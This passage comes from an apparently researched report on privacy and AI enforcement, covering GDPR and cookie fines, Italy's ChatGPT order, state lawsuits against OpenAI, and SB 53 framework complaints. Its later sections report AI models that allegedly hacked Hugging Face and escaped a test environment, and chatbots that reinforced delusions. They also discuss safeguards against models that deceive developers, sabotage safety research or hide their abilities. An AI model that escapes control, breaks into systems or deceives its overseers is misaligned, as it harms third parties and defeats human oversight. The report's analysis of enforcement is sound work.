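The following day, Google's Irish subsidiary took over formal responsibility for European users' data, a change the company had announced before the fine. Ireland's regulator therefore became responsible for later GDPR cases against Google. There is less evidence that the fine fixed Google's consent process. According to CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025), people creating a Google account still found it harder to refuse personalized advertising cookies than to accept them until October 2023, nearly five years after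 the fine. That finding was made under a different law and the defect was not identical, but both cases concerned account creation.

### Six years in Dublin

Ireland opened an inquiry into Google's use of location data in February 2020 and fined the company in September 2026. Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026) reports that the €403 million fine covered conduct between May 2018 and February 2020. Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated". Duball's *Ireland's DPC fines Google 403M euros to close 2020 location data inquiry* notes that Google had mentioned recent improvements when the inquiry began, so the fine can't have caused them. Earlier complaints from consumer groups may have prompted those changes.

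The delay made the penalty cheaper, because a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would value a €403 million fine due in six and a half years at about €215 million today. Other companies also spent those years not knowing whether the Irish authority would object to similar practices. The delay doesn't show that the authority is lenient, though, since it has also fined Meta €1.2 billion.

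### One click to accept, five to refuse

Cookies are small files that let websites recognize a visitor's browser, often for advertising. The EU's older ePrivacy Directive sets the rules for placing them. It has no lead-authority system, so the CNIL could act against Google without waiting for Ireland. In December 2020 it fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that in February 2021 the CNIL warned Google that its consent banners had to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them.

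Google did not change its banner in time. Refusing cookies took five clicks, compared with one to accept them, according to another law firm, Reed Smith. DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022) reports that in January 2022 the CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook. The CNIL gave both companies three months to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, after which each day of delay would cost €100,000.

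Reed Smith thought the CNIL had based the fines on the advertising revenue each company gained from people who would otherwise have refused. A fine equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain to be caught. The daily penalty was an even weaker deterrent, because Google's Irish subsidiary alone took in about €200 million a day in 2022, based on the turnover in the full decision (CNIL, 2025). Google still complied, perhaps because it feared larger fines later or because the order was too clear to dispute.

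In April 2022, Google's *New cookie choices in Europe* announced equal "Reject all" and "Accept all" buttons for people using Search and YouTube while signed out. The buttons appeared first in France, then across the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Google credited "specific direction" from the CNIL, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Meta also made similar changes outside France.

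The CNIL closed its order in July 2023 but did not give the new consent windows general approval, according to GRC Report's *Closing of Injunction Against Google LLC and GOOGLE IRELAND LIMITED*. Google had by then corrected the pages named in the order, but it did not add an equally easy refusal button to account creation until October 2023. In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another €325 million, partly for that delay and partly for showing Gmail users ads that looked like emails among their messages. The cookie violation affected more than 74 million accounts. The CNIL called Google negligent, given its two earlier cookie fines.

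Google kept the buttons it had added, but it had obeyed the order narrowly and left the same fault on a page the order didn't mention. The €325 million fine was still only about 0.1% of the group's annual turnover.

The Google and Facebook fines also appear to have had a limited effect on other companies. The CNIL began investigating the fashion retailer Shein in August 2023, more than a year after those fines, and later fined it €150 million, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). Shein said it would appeal. In October 2026 the CNIL fined the retailer Fnac €7 million because its app tracked shoppers who had not consented. CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application* notes that the case law on such trackers was already well established.

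Some websites have switched to "cookie walls", which require visitors to accept cookies before entering. CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025) reports that compliance is improving but that cookie walls are becoming more common. Cookie walls can be lawful, but a better banner does little for visitors who must accept tracking to read a page.

### What other websites did

The CNIL monitored the 1,000 most popular websites in France and counted the third-party cookies, mostly used for advertising, that each placed before the visitor clicked anything. According to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), the share placing more than six fell from 24% to 12% between January 2021 and August 2022, and the share placing none rose from 20% to 29%.

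This is fairly good evidence of substantive compliance because it measures tracking directly. However, the CNIL was judging its own program and had no comparison group. It had also issued 94 orders after checking 125 websites and imposed eight sanctions worth €421 million, so the effect of the fines can't be separated from that of the orders in these figures.

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) covered more countries and a longer period in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*. They replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries at 25 dates between 2018 and 2024 and used software to find the cookie banners and classify their buttons. Of the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. Toubiana works for the CNIL, which has an interest in the findings.

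In France, reject buttons became noticeably more common by March 2022, just after the Google and Facebook fines, and more common still by September, after Google announced its new banner. There was no similar rise after the CNIL published its guidance or when its grace period ended in March 2021. This suggests the fines had an effect that the guidance did not. But the French sample contained only 81 websites with a banner throughout, so a handful of sites could change the percentages.

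Across 23 countries, the share of sites with a reject button correlated more strongly with whether the authority had published guidance (0.62) than with the number of cookie cases (0.42). The number of cases accounts for about 18% of the variation, and even that link may not be causal, since countries where people care more about privacy may have both busier regulators and more sites with reject buttons. Denmark had the best record, with reject buttons on 61% of its sites, and the study lists no fines there. No fine obviously explains the second large improvement across Europe, in 2024, either.

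Slovakia reached 43% with no recorded cookie cases or guidance of its own. Dimova and colleagues suggest that enforcement elsewhere spilled over. A website in any country can copy Google's banner, and a company with one design for all of Europe changes it everywhere at once. Such spillover would differ from the assumption in the paper mill study that a fine's effect stops at the state line.

Pressure from private groups also had some effect. In May 2021, noyb contacted the owners of 500 websites about their consent banners, which came from the vendor OneTrust, before filing formal complaints. By August, 42% had corrected the problems. As with the FDA's letters, the recipients may have been careless rather than defiant. The vendors barely reacted to enforcement, probably because regulators usually pursued the websites. In 2024, 55% of sites using one popular vendor, Cookiebot, had a reject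 button, compared with 13% of those using another, Cookies Consent.

Changes in privacy policies came earlier and are harder to attribute to fines. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2019), Degeling, Utz and colleagues followed the most popular websites in each EU country and found that most sites with a privacy policy updated it around the date the GDPR took effect. No authority had yet fined anyone under the law, so the threat of fines was enough to prompt the updates.

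The GDPR had a weaker effect on tracking. *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022) cites research in which websites' connections to third parties fell by around 40% after the GDPR, while the structure of the companies exchanging cookie data stayed the same. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% in the week after the law took effect. The overall reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors. Regulators scrutinized that category most, which is some evidence that their attention matters.

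*Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) gives the most pessimistic assessment. It reviews 26 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law, none of which found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Lancieri blames this on companies knowing far more about their data practices than regulators or customers do, and on many companies being so powerful that dissatisfied customers have nowhere else to go. The proposed remedies include rewards for whistleblowers and lawsuits that pay for expert watchdog groups.

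Much of the improvement in cookie banners came in 2022 and 2024, too late for the studies Lancieri reviewed. Even so, a reject button is a small part of privacy, because a website can ask for consent properly regardless of what the company does with the data of people who accept.

Researchers know little about whether fines changed what companies spend on privacy, but investors' reactions suggest a reason to spend more. *GDPR* (2024), a study of how workers experienced the law, cites an estimate that companies' share prices fell by about 1% in the three days around a fine, which cost shareholders far more than the fine did. For a company worth €50 billion, a 1% fall is €500 million. In the deterrence model, this loss is part of R, the cost of publicity. It deters much less if the share price soon recovers, and researchers dispute whether it does.

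Users may also react to enforcement, though the evidence is thin. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) compared visits covered by the GDPR with visits outside its reach at 6,387 websites. Weekly visits had fallen by 10% after 18 months, and the losses kept growing during the first wave of fines. It does not claim that the fines caused this. The smallest sites lost 21% of their visits and the largest 9%, so the law did the least harm to the large companies, which also paid the biggest fines.

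### The fines Clearview never paid

Clearview AI, an American company, collected photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine that police can use to identify people. At least six European authorities found that it had broken data protection law.

| Authority | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million, 2022 | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million, 2022 | Overturned in 2023; regulator appealed |
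| Greece | €20 million, July 2022 | No reported payment |
| France | €20 million, October 2022 | Another €5.2 million in May 2023 for disobeying the order |
| Austria | No fine, 2023 | Order to delete one person's data |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million, September 2024 | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

The fines within the EU total €95.7 million, and as far as public reports show, Clearview has paid none of it. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Italians' data was still on the company's servers three years after the order to delete it. The Italian authority, which also took action against OpenAI, was asking the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to help formally notify Clearview.

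Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it because it does no business in Europe. It told the Dutch authority that it served only investigators and intelligence services outside the EU, according to Fortune (2024). Carter's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI £25.6M Over “Illegal Database”* recounts that a British tribunal accepted a related argument when it overturned Clearview's British fine. In October 2025 a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on jurisdiction and sent the case back.

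The French fine was the legal maximum for a company of Clearview's size, but nobody can collect it, so its expected cost to Clearview is zero. CPO Magazine argues that the decisions nonetheless deter similar companies and make it harder for Clearview to enter the European market. That is plausible, but Clearview's database still includes Europeans.

To find another way to put pressure on Clearview, the Dutch authority is considering whether it can hold the company's directors personally liable, according to Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO*. It might be easier to take action against directors who travel to Europe than to collect money from the company's American bank accounts.

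Most frontier AI developers resemble Google more than Clearview, because they have customers and staff in Europe and would lose a lot by leaving. A developer that operates from outside Europe and only publishes a model for download would be much harder to fine.

### Settlements read as precedent

American privacy enforcement depends more on settlements. Since the late 1990s, the FTC has policed privacy using its power to sue companies for "unfair or deceptive" practices. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) points out that nearly all of these cases had settled, so almost no court decisions explained what "unfair or deceptive" meant.

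Privacy lawyers therefore studied the settlements. The FTC publishes its complaints and the settlement terms, so lawyers can see which practices it objected to and what it demanded, and warn clients that engage in those practices. A settlement legally binds only the company that signs it, but Solove and Hartzog argued that in practice the settlements worked like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The early cases mostly involved companies that had broken their own privacy promises. Later ones set expectations for data security even where a company had promised little.

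These settlements often included no fine, because the FTC generally couldn't impose one for a first violation. If they changed other companies' conduct, they had an effect that orders and notices didn't have at the paper mills. One reason for the difference may be that a mill already knew its discharge limit, while a company under a vague privacy rule could learn from a settlement what the rule required.

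The weakness of this kind of precedent is that no court has tested it. A company may settle a doubtful claim because a trial costs more. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain reasonable data security, because the order was too vague to enforce. Companies had been accepting similar terms in settlements for years. Even a widely read settlement deters little if cases are rare. In a later article, *Enforcing Privacy Law*, Solove calls the enforcement of privacy laws "often weak and inadequate".

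A first settlement under SB 53 would probably be read just as closely. If it required a developer to have outside experts repeat its safety tests, lawyers at other developers would start asking whether outsiders could repeat their own tests and get the same results.

### Did uncertainty make privacy officers stronger?

Vague rules might have made companies take privacy more seriously. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued for this view in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), drawing on interviews with chief privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders in the field. The officers said that the FTC's broad standard, which changed with consumers' expectations, had increased their influence. No checklist could guarantee that a company was safe, so executives needed someone to predict what would anger the public or the regulator. Laws requiring companies to disclose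 data breaches also helped, because every breach in the news gave the officers an argument for a larger budget.

Bamberger and Mulligan later compared five countries in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found that privacy officers had the most influence in the United States and Germany. In France and Spain, where companies then had more detailed duties to register and document their data processing, privacy officers more often focused on meeting those formal requirements.

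The law professor Ari Waldman thinks this picture is too kind to companies. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and others who build products, and found that the privacy officers' ambitions rarely reached them. Many engineers understood privacy narrowly, as giving users notice or encrypting their data, and made design decisions without consulting a privacy specialist. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), which builds on Edelman's work on employment law, argues that companies fill in vague privacy laws with their own assessments, policies and audit trails, which regulators and courts then accept as proof of compliance.

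Bamberger and Mulligan argue that a vague law keeps a company worried that its current practices are not enough, while Waldman argues that the same vagueness lets the company decide what is enough. Which effect occurs probably depends on whether the enforcer accepts the company's paperwork. An officer who can warn that the FTC may sue over a feature despite the assessment has a reason to block the feature, but an officer whose assessment will end the inquiry has a reason to write a good assessment.

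The disagreement also comes partly from whom the researchers interviewed. Leading privacy officers are likely to work at companies that take them seriously, and they have some reason to describe their jobs as important. Engineers may not notice a privacy officer's work if it happens before a project reaches them. Neither side measured whether companies with stronger privacy officers collected less data, which would be the most direct test.

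Waldman's account fits Lancieri's review better, since privacy offices grew while researchers found little evidence that privacy had improved. But detailed rules can fail in a different way. Google fixed the banners the CNIL had named but left its sign-up page unchanged for another year and a half. For AI developers, it is useful to ask whether a safety officer has ever delayed a release, and whether engineers can describe what changed as a result.

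## Italy's and American states' actions over ChatGPT's users

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, forced ChatGPT offline in Italy four months after its release. Three years later, nine American states sued OpenAI over the chatbot's effects on its users, especially children. These were among the first government actions against a frontier developer. They mainly concerned personal data, teenagers and mental health, although the American suits also touched on catastrophic risk.

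### Italy's order and fine

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national regulator could act against it without waiting for a lead authority. On March 20, 2023, a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* recounts. Ten days later Italy's regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data immediately. It objected that OpenAI had not told people it was training models on their data, had no evident legal basis for it, and did not check whether users were at least 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

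On April 11 the Garante set conditions for ChatGPT's return, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, add an age check, and give people ways to object to training and to correct false information about themselves. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training and rely instead on consent or "legitimate interest", which needs no consent but lets people object. ChatGPT came back on April 28.

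| What OpenAI changed in April 2023 | Who got it |
|---|---|
| Public notice about the data it trains on | Everyone |
| Form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | People in Europe, including non-users |
| Procedure for erasing inaccurate information | People in Europe |
| Date of birth at sign-up, and an age confirmation for returning users | Italy |
| Switch that turns off chat history and keeps those chats out of training | Everyone |

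The history switch was probably the most useful of these changes, but Italy's order may not have prompted it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Reuters that it came from months of earlier work. She had an obvious reason to say so, but the switch appeared less than four weeks after the order, which is quick for a feature OpenAI had not already begun.

The other changes barely affected how OpenAI trained its models. The company now cites "legitimate interest" as its legal basis, but the training is the same except for people who find and submit the opt-out form. The age question stopped only children who answered honestly.

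The Garante did not announce a fine until December 2024, almost 21 months after the order. It fined OpenAI €15 million for training without an adequate legal ground and failing to inform users, and required the company to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). The Garante also faulted OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023 breach and for still having no adequate age check. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned.

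A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The annulment cancelled both the fine and the campaign order. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had taken over responsibility for European users in February 2024, nine months before the Garante reached its decision. Acting quickly in March 2023 may therefore have helped the Garante avoid this jurisdictional problem, since it had no Irish regulator to defer to at the time.

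The order changed OpenAI's conduct in four weeks, while the fine has had no visible effect. Lost Italian sales can't explain the difference. If the €15 million fine was nearly 20 times OpenAI's Italian revenue for the period, that revenue was under €1 million, and a month offline cost even less. OpenAI was more likely worried that other countries would also block ChatGPT. European authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT two weeks after the order. The order's conditions were also specific and inexpensive to meet, like those in the French order on cookie buttons.

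The order may have affected a rival. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU when it expanded access to most of the world in May 2023, and launched it there in July after answering questions from the Irish regulator. Google never said that Italy was the reason, and the Irish questions alone might explain the delay.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot Character.AI, alleging under the state's consumer protection law that the app endangered children. The company had barred under-18s from open-ended chats two months earlier, so the suit can't have caused that change.

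On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The state alleges in its *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it could encourage suicide, help people plan violence and make teenagers dependent on it. Its examples include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide, and a student who allegedly asked the chatbot about guns and crowds before killing two people at Florida State University.

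Four of the ten counts are brought under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. One of these also relies on the federal children's privacy law, which requires a parent's consent before a company collects data from a child under 13. The other six counts are for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance (harm to public health or safety).

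A company can answer some of these claims more easily than others. Florida quotes OpenAI's statement that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". If the only problem were deception, OpenAI could delete the sentence. But a design claim would stand even if OpenAI had never advertised. Florida's suit therefore gives developers more reason to change their products than a case about advertising alone would.

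The possible penalties are also far larger than under California's SB 53. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and it alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one willful violation for each of 10,000 children, the penalty could reach $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Florida is also seeking damages, better warnings and a ban on collecting young children's data without parental consent.

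Nine of the ten counts, all except fraud, name Altman as well as the company. Florida alleges that he directed or approved the unlawful conduct in general, and one of its main examples is the release of GPT-4o in 2024. It says that OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release and cut months of safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. Prosecutors needed less against Purdue's executives, whose authority to stop the wrongdoing was enough. If Florida wins, Altman could owe money himself, though companies often cover such costs for their executives.

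None of this is established. Florida took much of its account from press articles and complaints in private lawsuits, and it pleads everything except the defendants' public statements "upon information and belief". The state may obtain stronger evidence, since its Attorney General's Office also has an open criminal investigation into the university shooting. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the company's safety work and said it was "committed to getting this right", according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

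### The eight states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. They also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked into other companies, and Idaho warns in its suit of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

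The suits rely mainly on consumer protection law. Carolino (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* that Nebraska also invokes its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act. The states are copying a strategy that worked against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the newsletter Platformer. A New Mexico jury penalized Meta $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. In August 2026, Meta also agreed to a settlement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state. A lawyer at another AI developer would learn more about potential liability from those figures than from SB 53's penalty section.

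The states want changes to ChatGPT, damages, and penalties of up to $50,000 per violation in some states, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want OpenAI barred from developing self-improving models unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. This is an ambitious request for a consumer protection case. A judge who granted it would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, and researchers have no agreed test for it.

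OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. Platformer expects the company to argue in court that the people harmed were already in crisis, that its safeguards have improved, and that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida hearing a mother's suit against Character Technologies declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage.

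### What developers changed for children

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a more restricted model for under-18s | Private suits over a boy's death and harm to other children |
| August 2025 | Meta trains its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | Reuters report on Meta's internal rules; questions from senators |
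| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | Suit by Adam Raine's parents; letter from attorneys general; federal information request |
| November 2025 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats | Private suits; federal information request; proposed federal ban |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT | OpenAI's own announcement in September 2025 |
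| January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to its AI characters | Approaching trial in New Mexico |
| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's suit; investigation by 42 states |

The order of events around September 2025 is the best evidence of what prompted OpenAI to announce parental controls. Raine's parents sued on August 26, and OpenAI announced the controls on September 2. The FTC did not demand information from OpenAI, Meta and five other companies until September 11, so its request can't have prompted the announcement. Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* describes a letter that state attorneys general sent to AI developers the day before the Raine suit. But that letter focused on Meta's chatbots, and the suit and the coverage of the son's death seem the likelier cause. OpenAI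 said that the work was already under way, which may well be true, but the suit and the coverage may still have influenced when it announced the controls.

Age estimation and ChatGPT for Teens look more like plans OpenAI already had. In September 2025, the company announced that it would estimate users' ages and give under-18s a different version of ChatGPT. Florida's suit could have sped up the teen product, but it came too late to have prompted it. Italy had criticized OpenAI's age checks when it fined the company, but a court suspended the fine six months before OpenAI announced the new system.

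Government action seems to have mattered more at Meta and Character Technologies, which also faced private suits and bad press. No change in the table followed a final judgment or a fine that the company had to pay. Companies acted while the outcome was uncertain and they might still influence it.

The dates also suggest specific deterrence, meaning that a suit affects the company sued more than its rivals. The mother of a boy who died sued Character Technologies in October 2024, and that company introduced its teen model within two months. OpenAI launched parental controls eleven months after that suit, but only about a month after the Raines sued OpenAI. This is weak evidence because it is a single comparison between different products.

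It is much less clear that children are safer. Florida complains that parental controls work only if a parent and child choose to link their accounts, and that parents can't see what the child has told ChatGPT. According to Fortune, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT for Teens don't work as intended. The group wants OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until they do. Excluding teenagers, as Character.AI did from open-ended chats, is harder to dismiss as symbolic because the company gives up users.

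### Does child safety crowd out larger risks?

If developers focus their safety work on the harms they are sued over, cases about teenagers could draw effort away from rarer and larger dangers. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. When an employer rewards only one of a worker's two tasks, the other suffers if both compete for the worker's time.

The gap in penalties makes the worry reasonable. If a developer sees a 10% chance of a judgment like New Mexico's $942 million and a 10% chance of SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the expected costs are about $94 million and $100,000. A company that considered only those costs would spend almost everything on the first problem. Developers also have other reasons to fear catastrophes, including the damage to themselves, but the lawsuits don't strengthen those reasons.

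There is little direct evidence that this has happened, and developers don't publish how they divide safety staff between child protection and catastrophic risk. The best-known retreat from work on extreme risks has been attributed to commercial pressure instead. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, before the first of the lawsuits in the table, and Jan Leike, who had led it, blamed the company's preference for "shiny products".

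How much protecting users competes with reducing catastrophic risk depends on what enforcers ask for. A parental dashboard would not stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers, although the engineers who build the dashboard might never have worked on that problem anyway. Longer testing before release and safety staff with the power to delay a launch would help with both. The allegation that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week is as relevant to catastrophic risk as to teenagers' safety. A settlement that set the testing schedule could therefore do more for overall safety than one that added another setting for parents.

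Enforcers' time is limited too, but the same offices have worked on both kinds of case. Two months before suing over ChatGPT, Iowa led 15 states in demanding answers about an OpenAI model that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama went further and subpoenaed OpenAI's documents on the incident under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The state could thus use an ordinary consumer law to investigate a loss-of-control incident, in which an AI system acts outside its developer's limits and the developer fails to prevent it.

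Legal theories, campaigners and lawyers have moved the same way. California's suit of November 2026 over OpenAI's escaped agents alleges public nuisance and deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Florida had pleaded both theories in June. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, is a plaintiff in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a private suit against five developers over loss of control. Matthew Platkin, who had sued Meta over children's safety as New Jersey's attorney general, is one of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

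The borrowed legal theories may not fit the larger risks as well. Consumer protection law works best when a company has misled its customers, but an agent that escapes during internal testing can harm people who never used the product or read about it. Public nuisance law covers such people more naturally, but courts don't always accept these claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched nuisance law too far. A similar defeat over ChatGPT would weaken later nuisance claims about escaped agents. A defeat on free speech grounds would probably weaken them less, since breaking into a computer is not speech.

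## Complaints that OpenAI broke its own safety framework

The states suing over ChatGPT rely mostly on laws that apply to any company. SB 53 adds a duty that applies only to large frontier developers, who decide most of what it requires. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer that violates its published framework therefore also violates the law.

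The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside testers, and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. SB 53 sets no thresholds of its own, so a developer has to run only the tests it promises, and it may promise none. A developer may change its framework at any time, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also summarize the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results.

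Under the ban on false or misleading statements, no frontier developer may mislead the public about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework. The exception covers a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so honesty alone is not enough. The exception applies only to statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its own framework and therefore fails to follow it could still be liable.

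### GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, made the first public accusation under this rule in February 2026. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released a few days earlier, and the company's Preparedness Framework, which rates how dangerous a model's capabilities are. Fortune (2026) reported that, under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated "high" in any risk area until it has safeguards in place. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity.

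OpenAI added safeguards against people misusing the model, including automated monitoring and identity checks for some users, but the complaint concerned harm the model might cause on its own initiative. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework calls for separate safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. Midas said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

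In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It conceded that a reader could think the framework required these safeguards for internal use of any model rated high for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

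OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can hack but cannot work for long without human help has less opportunity for sabotage. The company also disclosed its reading on the day of the release. But a clarification issued with the release it justifies is weak evidence of what the framework originally meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Midas added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

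Even on OpenAI's reading, its evidence was thin. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It rated the model high for cybersecurity because it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, yet it treated autonomy as absent because the substitute tests had not demonstrated it. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI wrote that the model's success in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Its improved autonomy may still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind, but the company had no established threshold to check it against.

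OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring of internal use did not operate in real time and would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI probably lacked at least some of them. The case would therefore depend almost entirely on what the framework means.

No court has ruled on how to read a developer's safety framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and a judge could treat a safety framework the same way. Excusing developers when their frameworks are ambiguous would give them a reason to write ambiguously.

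### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI needs under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI continued to use the Preparedness Framework alongside it.

Midas complained again in September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Governance Framework describes risk tiers from one to three, but OpenAI had not assigned a tier to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Midas counted these omissions as at least three violations. It particularly objected to the lack of a tier for loss of control, because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment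 that summer.

OpenAI answered that it was confident in its compliance and that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation of our approach to managing the most serious risks". It said the Governance Framework explains how those practices fit specific legal requirements. The answer doesn't explain why the tiers were missing.

OpenAI promised less in the Governance Framework than the complaint implies. The company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly commits to publishing a tier for each model. It set no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risk categories, and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. An attorney general who sued only over the failure to publish tiers could well lose.

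A stronger claim would rely on both the framework and SB 53. OpenAI wrote that it estimates the severity and probability of loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results. OpenAI could reply that the GPT-6 Astra card does this, with about 50 pages on the model's alignment and how well people can monitor it. The court would then have to decide whether those pages, which report test results without a conclusion, count as a summary of an assessment.

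The missing tier hardly matters for cyberattacks, because the Governance Framework's second and third cyber tiers closely resemble the Preparedness Framework's "High" and "Critical" levels. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, and readers can convert that rating into a Governance Framework tier. They can't do this for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework covers only one part of that risk, a model's ability to improve AI systems.

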